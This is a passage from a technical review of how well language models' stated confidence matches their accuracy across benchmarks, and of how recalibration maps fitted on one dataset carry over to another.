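*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models often stated confidence above 85 per cent, particularly for wrong answers, and that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. When the researchers asked the models to examine their own reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse. This is compatible with most of what Yoon and colleagues found, because reasoning models can be better calibrated than ordinary chat models and still be overconfident. The main disagreement is over whether more reasoning improves calibration, which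 may depend on the model and on how much it has already written.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) measured stated confidence in a DeepSeek model as its reasoning grew longer. Without reasoning, AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.80. Stated confidence nearly matched the semantic entropy of repeated answers after about 200 tokens on factual questions and about 3,500 on mathematics. The paper suggests that the model has no hidden information about its uncertainty and must try out several answers to estimate it.

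The adapters trained by Nakkiran and colleagues are evidence that a model has information about its uncertainty, at least for direct answers. With a little training, the adapters predicted the model's distribution of answers from the question alone, so the information was available before the model wrote anything. An AUROC near 0.5 shows that a model doesn't state this information, but the model may still have it.

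## How calibration error varies across benchmarks for one model

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.88. On a benchmark where it gets 95 per cent right, its overconfidence is 0.88 − 0.95 = −0.07. On one where it gets 60 per cent right, its overconfidence is 0.88 − 0.60 = +0.28. The same model would look slightly underconfident to a researcher who ran only the first benchmark and badly overconfident to one who ran only the second. The error would stay the same only if confidence rose and fell by as much as accuracy.

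Real models aren't this rigid, but their confidence does move too little. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, the stated confidence of 11 models averaged 88 per cent and their accuracy 79 per cent. Weighting the six question sets by size gives about 81 and 72 per cent instead, with the same gap of 9 points. The gap varies greatly from set to set. This table averages the paper's full results over the 11 models, and adds the overconfidence of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3:

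| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.96 | 0.91 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 0.82 | 0.92 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 0.59 | 0.84 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.15 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 0.53 | 0.61 | +0.07 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
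| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 0.52 | 0.69 | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

The models were slightly more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading passages, although they got far fewer of the puzzles right. GPT-4o was underconfident by 0.14 on the reading passages and overconfident by 0.50 on the logic puzzles. The researchers dropped every question that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form, which left only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles, but a gap of 0.50 is much too large to be sampling noise.

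On HaluEval, unlike the other benchmarks, the models judge an answer that the prompt presents as their own. About half of these answers are deliberately false, so "accuracy" here is the share of answers that are true. Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident by 0.44 on this set, and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, by 0.08.

Across 11 models, those most overconfident on SciQ also tended to be the most overconfident on SAT-EN, with a correlation of 0.93 calculated from the paper's figures. Both are easy multiple-choice sets, though the average error more than doubled between them. The order of the models didn't carry over to HaluEval, a different kind of task. The correlation between overconfidence on HaluEval and on SAT-EN is about −0.2, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models.

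### Changing only the difficulty

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the table can't show which of these matters most. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

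Official US life tables give the probability that such a man dies within any range of ages, and the researchers compare the model's confidence with that probability. This avoids the noise that chance outcomes add to an ordinary ECE. The best possible guesses would be right only 56.8 per cent of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53 and 55 per cent, so their guesses were almost as good as possible, and their errors were mainly in their confidence.

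On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92.0 per cent. Accuracy rose by 82 percentage points and confidence by 46, a little over half as much. If confidence rose linearly with accuracy between these two points, the two would be equal at about 66 per cent, and the model would be overconfident below that level and underconfident above it.

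Models differed widely in how much their overconfidence grew with difficulty, defined as 1 minus the best achievable probability. For each model, the researchers fitted a line whose slope gives the increase in overconfidence as difficulty goes from 0 to 1. If a model guesses nearly optimally, a slope of 0 means that its confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that its confidence does not change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, with a confidence of about 80 per cent that hardly depended on the margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception among the chat models, with a slope of 0.19.

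Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. A language model used as a judge found strong evidence of specific table values in 71 per cent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But it found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers, and on the 692 questions where it found no evidence, that model's slope was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o on a similar number of such questions. Memorization therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between reasoning and chat models, though some of the chat models are also older or smaller, which may explain part of it.

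The reasoning models were better calibrated than the chat models on LifeEval, but not on every other benchmark. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.04, against 0.15 for the chat models. On SciQ both groups averaged between 0.06 and 0.07, and on SAT-EN both were close to 0.15. The worst-calibrated reasoning model on SAT-EN was o3, with an ECE of 0.22, compared with 0.03 on LifeEval.

### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

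Psychologists have documented this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of how hard a question is, it will tend to be too close to the average, which makes it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones correctly. It mistakes a quarter of each kind for the other. Three quarters of the questions that look easy are easy, so the model gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80 per cent of that group right. By the same calculation, it gets 60 per cent of the questions that look hard right. If it states a confidence of 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, it is perfectly calibrated on the mixture.

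Suppose the easy questions are made into one benchmark and the hard questions into another. On the easy benchmark, mean confidence is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 and accuracy is 0.9. On the hard one, mean confidence is 0.65 and accuracy is 0.5. The model is therefore underconfident by 0.15 on the easy benchmark and overconfident by 0.15 on the hard one, even though it made the best possible use of the information it had. No single shift in its confidence can fix both errors, so the model would need to distinguish easy questions from hard ones more accurately.

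This explanation fits collections of ordinary questions better than it fits LifeEval, where the prompt states the margin. A model's 34 per cent confidence in a one-year margin reflects that the question is hard, but the model doesn't calculate how hard. The small slopes of the reasoning models suggest that working through the numbers removes most of the effect on this task.

Michael and colleagues describe the hard-easy effect in AI as new, but *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident on both. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model in the LifeEval study, was likewise overconfident on all six sets.

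Models also seem to have only a rough idea of how difficult a task is when asked directly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study based on a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. They recognised the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the others barely tracked their own success. For this reason, some newer training methods try to align confidence with difficulty.

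### A shared sense of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting tested whether 20 models could identify their own strengths, which a model might do even if it misjudges difficulty in general. They used six benchmarks: SQuAD without its Wikipedia passages, MMLU-Pro, LegalBench (a set of legal tasks), two mathematics sets and a scientific programming set. The models answered yes or no when asked whether they could solve a question, rather than stating a probability, and the share of yes answers served as a model's confidence level.

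Models that often answered yes in one test tended to do so in others, with a median correlation of about 0.5 between tests. The paper interprets this as evidence that a confidence habit carries over between benchmarks, but the figure rests on five columns of results, three from the mathematics set MathBench and two from SQuAD, which differ in how or when the researchers asked for the judgment. Four of the ten possible pairs of columns compare a benchmark with itself, and the other six all compare MathBench with SQuAD, so the median doesn't show how strong the link between the two benchmarks is.

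Even a perfect correlation would be about the level of confidence, not calibration error. A constant confidence of 0.88, as above, gives very different calibration errors on easy and hard benchmarks.

For their main result, Moran and Whiting tested whether models share one ranking of questions by how easy they look and differ only in how far down the ranking they answer yes. If ten questions are ranked this way, and model A answers yes to the top eight and model B to the top five, they disagree on three questions, and A answers yes to all three. The test used tetrachoric factor analysis, which estimates the hidden scale behind yes-or-no answers. On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in confidence. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, and the mathematics and programming results violated the method's assumptions.

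Models largely agree about which factual questions look hard, but it is less clear whether those questions really are hard. On SQuAD, the shared scale of confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with a similar scale of actual performance. Removing the questions on which nearly all models agreed lowered it to 0.23. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the same step lowered it from 0.43 to 0.08. Removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation, so part of the drop is weak evidence about the models. In one clear exception, the correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 on MathBench when models gave their judgments after solving the problems.

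A stricter test compares two models on questions where one answers yes to the confidence question and the other answers no. If confidence reflects ability, the model that answers yes should do better on those questions. On SQuAD, the average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. It also disappeared among such models on every other benchmark except MathBench, where it came from pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before answering the confidence question.

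The researchers also asked some models for the same judgment 20 times and compared the share of yes answers with the average judgment of all the models. Claude 3 Haiku's own judgment predicted its success on SQuAD with an AUROC of 0.62, while the group's average reached 0.75. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, both reached 0.63. Averaging over many models cancels some of their quirks, which gave the group an advantage. A yes or no is also a crude measure because it treats confidences of 0.6 and 0.95 alike, so the test could have missed small amounts of self-knowledge.

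Despite these results, a model could still be well calibrated even if its confidence were based entirely on an estimate of difficulty that it shares with other models, as long as that estimate is accurate. But if the models' confidence is based on surface features such as length or vocabulary, as Moran and Whiting suggest, calibration should hold only on benchmarks where those features correlate with difficulty.

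In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the text in which a model reasoned about its confidence, using features such as the number of hedging words. They then tested it on other benchmarks. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.77 on the benchmark it was trained on. Between the two mathematics sets, it was 0.64 in one direction and 0.68 in the other. It was 0.67 from SQuAD to LegalBench, but only 0.51 from LegalBench to SQuAD. All other combinations were close to 0.50, which is chance. The paper's matrix shows most of the signal preserved from SQuAD to LegalBench but not in reverse, although its text describes the pair as preserving most of the signal.

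### The same models on arithmetic and obscure facts

The broadest comparison across benchmarks comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared the confidence that three models stated before answering with their success rates. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy first and the ECE of its stated confidence second:

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.93, 0.014 | 0.94, 0.018 | 0.96, 0.012 |
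| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.90, 0.031 | 0.83, 0.088 | 0.96, 0.005 |
| MMLU | 0.70, 0.188 | 0.79, 0.111 | 0.84, 0.073 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49, 0.322 | 0.60, 0.276 | 0.65, 0.169 |
| GPQA | 0.44, 0.371 | 0.50, 0.382 | 0.67, 0.126 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 0.47, 0.291 | 0.21, 0.521 | 0.69, 0.109 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.02, 0.380 | 0.03, 0.549 | 0.04, 0.359 |

When the benchmarks are ordered from highest to lowest accuracy, Qwen3-8B's ECE rises from each benchmark to the next. For each of the other two models, only one neighbouring pair of benchmarks breaks this pattern. A benchmark's subject matters much less than the model's accuracy on it. Qwen3-8B has an ECE of 0.018 on one mathematics benchmark and 0.521 on another, and the second figure is close to its ECE on obscure facts.

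The confidence of these models does respond to difficulty. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence was within 0.02 of its accuracy of 0.94. On SimpleQA Verified, its ECE and accuracy imply a mean confidence of about 0.58, assuming that its confidence was too high throughout. Accuracy was 0.90 lower on SimpleQA Verified than on GSM8K, but mean confidence was only roughly 0.36 lower. As on LifeEval, confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy but by much less.

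The capability loss, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and success rate, shows the same contrast. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.467 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.046 on GSM8K. The second figure looks excellent, but a flat confidence would have done slightly better. The loss of a flat confidence equal to the model's accuracy is the variance of its success rates, and one can work this out from the loss that Yang and colleagues report for random confidence:

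random loss = 1/3 − accuracy + accuracy² + variance

On GSM8K, always stating 0.94 would have given a loss of 0.041, which is lower than the loss from the model's own estimates. On SimpleQA Verified, always stating 0.03 would have given a loss of 0.008 instead of 0.467. The good result on GSM8K therefore shows only that high confidence suits an easy benchmark. The model's confidence there was little help in predicting which questions it would get wrong, since the rank correlation between its confidence and its success rate was only 0.06.

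gpt-oss-20b had more of this ability on some benchmarks. On AIME, its loss was 0.058, about half that of a flat confidence, and the rank correlation was 0.72. On SimpleQA Verified the correlation was still 0.33, but the loss was 0.189, against 0.005 for a flat confidence. Its confidence could partly sort these questions by difficulty and was still far too high.

The pattern can reverse when confidence is measured another way. Yang and colleagues asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct whether it could answer a question and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. ECE was 0.248 on GSM8K and 0.085 on SimpleQA Verified. When the model stated its confidence instead, it was far better calibrated on GSM8K than on SimpleQA Verified.

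At least for stated confidence, a model's accuracy on a new benchmark seems to predict its calibration error there better than its calibration error on an old benchmark does. Developers publish accuracy far more often than calibration, so users can often roughly estimate the error. Measuring it still requires graded answers and the model's confidence in each.

### Asking before and after the answer

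Newer models show differences between tasks too. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they solved a problem and again after they saw their own answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of real mathematics questions from an online forum, and a set of logic riddles. These are the ECEs:

| Task | GPT-5.4 before | GPT-5.4 after | Claude Sonnet 4.6 before | Claude Sonnet 4.6 after |
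|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Both models were best calibrated on trivia, whether they gave their confidence before or after the answer. On logic, Claude was better calibrated than GPT-5.4 before answering, but GPT-5.4 was clearly better afterwards. Seeing an answer made Claude's calibration on logic worse, but on mathematics it raised the AUROC of Claude's confidence from 0.50 to 0.79. Testing Claude only on mathematics would therefore have favoured asking afterwards, which was the worse method on logic.

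Kale capped every output at 450 tokens. That is plenty for a trivia answer but may have cut off some mathematical solutions and logical deductions, which would lower accuracy on the tasks where ECE was high. The paper doesn't tabulate accuracy by task, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in ECE comes from accuracy alone.

A second part of the study separates the effect of language from that of knowledge. Translating all three sets into Marathi, an Indian language, changed ECE by no more than about 0.05. But on 201 new questions about local events, written by Marathi speakers, GPT-5.4's ECE before answering was 0.421, compared with 0.195 on the English trivia, and Claude's was 0.378, compared with 0.071. Kale points out that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways. They are probably also much harder for the models, in which case the hard-easy effect would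 predict the same result.

The self-rating that best predicts a model's failures may depend on the task. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models rated their answers on several scales from 1 to 10 across 38 tasks. Ratings of how much effort the task took best predicted failure on reasoning tasks, while ratings of ability and confidence did best on recall tasks. On average, using the best scale raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone. The researchers picked the best scale after seeing the results, so the gain would probably be smaller if the scale had to be chosen in advance. Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence ratings.

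### Frontier models on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is one of the few with a leaderboard that lists calibration beside accuracy. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, models state a confidence with each answer, and the leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. With gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 in two equal groups, ECE is 0.30 and the root-mean-square error is 0.36.

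The root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Adding it to accuracy therefore gives an upper limit on mean confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the leaderboard's results for 1 May 2026, and the last column below adds this limit (all figures in per cent):

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on mean confidence |
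|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 41 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8 | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4 | 80 | 84 |

Accuracy is about ten times higher at the top of the table than at the bottom, yet the limit on mean confidence stays between 82 and 97 per cent. If mean confidence was close to that limit, as it would be for models that rarely state low confidence, the stronger models have smaller calibration errors mainly because they get more questions right, not because they are much more cautious.

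Models can express lower confidence on these questions, though. On the leaderboard of August 2025, one model had an accuracy of 22 per cent and a calibration error of 72. Another had an accuracy of 20 per cent and a calibration error of 34, so its mean confidence can't have been above about 54 per cent. Accuracy explains much of the variation between benchmarks for a single model, but two models with nearly the same accuracy can still have very different calibration errors.

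The way the questions were chosen also exaggerates older models' overconfidence. Scale AI accepted an exact-answer question for review only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Those models were bound to score badly, so almost any confidence they stated would look too high. The same applies to GPT-4 models on SimpleQA. Later models weren't used to select the questions, so their errors are fairer evidence, but they are still tested on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong.

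Accuracy has continued to rise since May. Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2 per cent on a version of the exam called Diamond. If stated confidence stays near its old level, overconfidence will shrink as accuracy rises, even if the model gets no better at identifying questions it can't answer. Faulty questions will then have a larger effect on measured calibration error. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a continually corrected version of the benchmark, updated in September 2026, for use when models reach the noise ceiling of the original. Near that ceiling, a model that gives a correct answer with high confidence will sometimes count as overconfident because the answer key is wrong.

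## Recalibrating on one dataset and applying the correction to another

If a model's confidence is wrong in a predictable way, researchers can correct it without changing the model's answers. They usually use a recalibration map, a function that converts raw confidence into corrected confidence. Fitting a map is easy once someone has graded a few hundred answers, but a new task has no graded answers yet. Researchers have therefore fitted maps on one set of questions and applied them to another. Some of these maps worked almost as well as a map fitted on the new questions, and some were worse than no correction.

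### Three standard maps

Temperature scaling, which Jiang and colleagues used, corrects all of a model's option probabilities with a single constant, the temperature. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes fitting as choosing the temperature that minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose a model answers a set of two-option questions with a confidence of 0.9 on each and gets 70 per cent right. The best temperature is about 2.6, which lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.7.

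Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, needs only one score s for each answer and has two fitted constants, a and b:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The score can be the logarithm of the odds, ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), where c is the raw confidence, but it doesn't have to come from a probability. The second constant allows corrections that a temperature can't make. Suppose the same model also gives some answers a confidence of 0.6 and gets 45 per cent of those right. A temperature of 2.6 turns 0.6 into 0.54, and with two options no temperature can lower confidence in the chosen one below 0.5. Logistic scaling with a = 0.58 and b = −0.44 returns 0.70 and 0.45, which match the model's accuracy on the two groups of answers.

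Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as raw confidence rises. It replaces each confidence level with the accuracy measured there, but where a level has lower accuracy than the one below it, the method merges the two and assigns both their joint accuracy. For example, if a model gives equally many answers at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and its accuracy at those levels is 50, 80 and 60 per cent, the corrected values are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. The correction can follow almost any rising shape, but it needs more graded answers than the other two methods because chance results at one level can create a false step.

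These maps mostly change the size of the confidences and do little to improve their ranking. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, a 2026 test of yes-or-no questions about causes, higher temperatures lowered the ECE of a Gemma model on several question sets but hardly changed its AUROC.

### When a map carries over

Let g_A(c) be the model's accuracy on dataset A when its confidence is c. With enough graded answers from A, the ideal map replaces c with g_A(c). On dataset B, the answers with that raw confidence are right with frequency g_B(c), so the remaining error is:

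error left on B = Σ (share of B's answers with confidence c) × |g_A(c) − g_B(c)|

If the map gives several confidence levels the same value, as isotonic regression may, errors at those levels can partly cancel, making the ECE lower than this.

The map transfers perfectly if each level of confidence has the same accuracy on both datasets, even if the model is often very confident on A and seldom on B. But the map can be hard to fit at confidence levels that are rare on A. If only 20 answers on A have a confidence near 0.6, the estimate of g_A(0.6) has a standard error of about 0.11, and B may have thousands of answers at that level.

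Suppose that on A, answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 70 per cent of the time, so the map sends 0.9 to 0.7. The same map has very different effects elsewhere:

| Dataset | Accuracy at raw confidence 0.9 | Error before the map | Error after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The map introduces an error of 0.2 on B, where there was none, and halves the error of 0.4 on C. At this level of confidence, it helps on any dataset where accuracy is below 0.8, the midpoint between the raw and corrected confidence. A map fitted on one dataset can therefore be quite inaccurate on another and still improve calibration there, provided the model is clearly overconfident on both. Post-trained models are often overconfident, which may be why a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues'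 post-trained model on three different tests. Applying such a map is risky on easy benchmarks, where the same models tend to be underconfident.

The meaning of a confidence score can change for reasons other than difficulty, such as the number of correct answers a question has. A model asked to name a Nobel laureate in physics may give ten different answers in ten samples, all correct, so its samples agree as little as if it were guessing. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of correct answers grew, accuracy rose and confidence fell. Methods with excellent calibration on single-answer questions were poorly calibrated on sets that mixed single-answer and multiple-answer questions. A recalibration map fitted on single-answer questions would assign low confidence to answers with low agreement, which is wrong for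 the laureate question.

### Correcting for a change in accuracy

When B is simply harder or easier than A, one can adjust the map without refitting it. The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with confidence c is right are the product of two factors:

odds at c = (share of right answers ÷ share of wrong answers) × (frequency of c among right answers ÷ frequency of c among wrong answers)

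If only the first factor differs between the datasets, then:

odds at c on B = odds at c on A × (odds of overall accuracy on B ÷ odds of overall accuracy on A)

Suppose the map from A returns 0.7, and overall accuracy is 60 per cent on A and 30 per cent on B. The odds are 7/3 for the returned value, 3/2 for accuracy on A and 3/7 for accuracy on B. The corrected odds are 7/3 × (3/7 ÷ 3/2) = 2/3, which is a confidence of 0.4. In logistic scaling, this correction changes b and keeps a.

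The correction requires an estimate of accuracy on B, and a rough estimate leaves the corrected confidence uncertain. If 30 of 100 graded answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 21 and 39 per cent, and the corrected confidence between 0.29 and 0.50.

It also rests on the strong assumption that right answers have the same distribution of raw confidence on both datasets, and that wrong answers do too. AUROC depends only on those two distributions, so it would have to be equal on A and B, but it often differs. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reports that the AUROC of P(True) for Gemma 2 9B is 0.60 on TriviaQA, 0.48 on SciQ and 0.82 on PopQA. Questions with several correct answers also violate the assumption. If right answers have higher average confidence than wrong ones, the assumption implies that confidence rises with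 accuracy, but on these questions confidence falls as accuracy rises.

### Maps between sets of factual questions

The same paper offers a full grid of transfers. Its method, truth anchoring or TAC, trains a small neural network whose only input is one raw score and whose output is the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers applied it to ten scores, including sequence probability, stated confidence and semantic entropy. For Ministral 3 8B, the average ECE over the ten scores was:

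| Map fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Every recalibration map fitted on one dataset reduced calibration error when applied to another. Maps transferred between TriviaQA and SciQ kept most of the improvement achieved by maps fitted on the target dataset. The gains were smaller when PopQA was the source or the target, and a map fitted on TriviaQA removed only about a quarter of the error on PopQA. The paper attributes this to PopQA's many obscure entities. The raw errors were so large that almost any sensible map would have reduced them, so comparing transferred maps with those fitted on the target dataset is more informative than comparing them with no map.

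In one case, the correction made the ranking of answers worse. With a map fitted on SciQ, average AUROC on PopQA fell from 0.77 to 0.71. A map that always rises with the raw score can't change the ranking, but TAC's network doesn't have to rise. One of the ten scores, CoE-R, which is computed from the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.35 on SciQ, meaning that it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. After fitting, its AUROC was 0.65, exactly what reversing the order would give. On PopQA, the raw score already tended to rank right answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.72. Reversing it there would give 0.28, which alone would lower the average over the ten scores by about 0.045, most of the observed drop. This is a good reason to require that a map never falls as the raw score rises if it will be reused on another dataset.

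A few labels from the new task can work as well as a large dataset from another task, but not reliably. On SciQ, fitting TAC on 32 graded answers cut ECE by 0.22, slightly more than the map fitted on TriviaQA did, but fitting it on 128 answers cut ECE by only 0.19. On TriviaQA, fitting on 64 answers did slightly worse than the map fitted on SciQ, and fitting on 128 did slightly better.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids grades by relying on base models, which are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions. The simplest form of the method feeds the post-trained model's answer to the base model and uses the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. Another form, BaseCal-Proj, needs less compute. It trains a linear function to convert the post-trained model's final activations into those of the base model, which requires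 questions but no correct answers.

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues trained BaseCal-Proj on one of four sets of factual questions (SQuAD, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions) and applied it to the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, average ECE was 0.0005 lower out of domain than in domain. With temperature scaling, which did use graded answers, it was 0.0886 higher out of domain, and in the worst case across three models it was 0.2164 higher. Tan and colleagues attribute these increases to changes in accuracy between datasets, which the odds correction addresses.

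A difference near zero doesn't mean that the error is small, however. A method with an ECE of 0.3 everywhere would also have a difference of zero. The in-domain errors for Llama look quite different:

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 |

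BaseCal-Proj's error averages 0.20 over the four sets, both in-domain and out-of-domain. Temperature scaling has a much lower in-domain average, 0.06, but loses more of its benefit in transfer. If the reported difference covers only pairs of different datasets, its out-of-domain average is about 0.15, still lower than BaseCal-Proj's. These results favour temperature scaling for someone who has graded answers from a similar task. BaseCal-Proj roughly halves the raw error for someone who has none.

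A related method, from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), uses the base model only to fit a temperature. On the questions where both models choose the same option, it finds the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This doesn't require graded answers, so the temperature can be fitted directly on the new task. When Tan and colleagues ran the method on MMLU, Llama's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.047, compared with 0.034 for BaseCal-Proj. The method suits multiple-choice questions, because two models rarely write the same free-form answer token for token.

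### Maps fitted on general instructions

A map meant to serve every task would naturally be fitted on a broad collection of instructions and model answers, such as Alpaca GPT-4. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that fitting on Alpaca GPT-4 worked almost as well as fitting on data from the target task. The paper's map applies to single tokens. For each range of the top token's probability, it records how often the next token of the reference text was the model's first choice, its second choice, and so on. The model then samples only from the ranks that were correct often enough.

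The researchers fitted one map on Alpaca and another on GSM8K's training questions, and compared majority votes over 32 samples on GSM8K's test questions. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, got 46.5 per cent right with the Alpaca map, 47.4 per cent with the GSM8K map and 38.6 per cent with unrestricted sampling. The version with 14 billion parameters got 93.3, 93.8 and 93.5 per cent respectively.

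This is weaker evidence for transfer than it looks, because the outcome is accuracy, not calibration error, and the map affects accuracy only through the cutoff between permitted and forbidden tokens. A crude cutoff may be enough, since a fixed rule that discards every token with a probability below 0.05, without using a map, gave the smallest model 46.7 per cent accuracy. No map made a real difference for the large model, so the two maps' results could hardly have differed. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the relation between token probability and correctness is a general property of language models, and that a calibration set may only need to match the target's format.

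Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured calibration error directly, and their results are much less encouraging. They fitted a temperature on Alpaca, a general instruction set, and applied it to a mixture of four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of medical exam questions. These are the ECEs for four post-trained models:

| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from the same benchmarks |
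|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca worsened the calibration of two models. It was nearly ideal for OLMo, but for Mistral it removed less than a quarter of the error that an in-domain temperature removed. A user could not have predicted these outcomes from the uncorrected errors. The format changed along with the subject, from free text to option letters. A temperature fitted on free text has to suit every token of a long answer, and most of those tokens are ordinary words that have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

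### Corrections that adapt to the task

One remedy is to predict a separate temperature for each task from its questions. Thermometer, by Shen and colleagues, is a small network that takes the model's activations on a question as input and outputs a number. The average of these numbers over a task's questions is the temperature for that task. The network is trained on graded answers from many tasks, but setting the temperature for a new task requires only its questions.

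For Llama 2 Chat 7B, the researchers held out each of MMLU's 57 subjects in turn and trained on the other 56. They also trained on six sets of free-form questions and tested on six others. There the model judged whether its own answer was correct, and the map corrected the probability of "Yes" or "No". The average ECEs were:

| Correction | Held-out MMLU subjects | Held-out free-form sets |
|---|---|---|
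| None | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| One temperature from the other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Temperature from the task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

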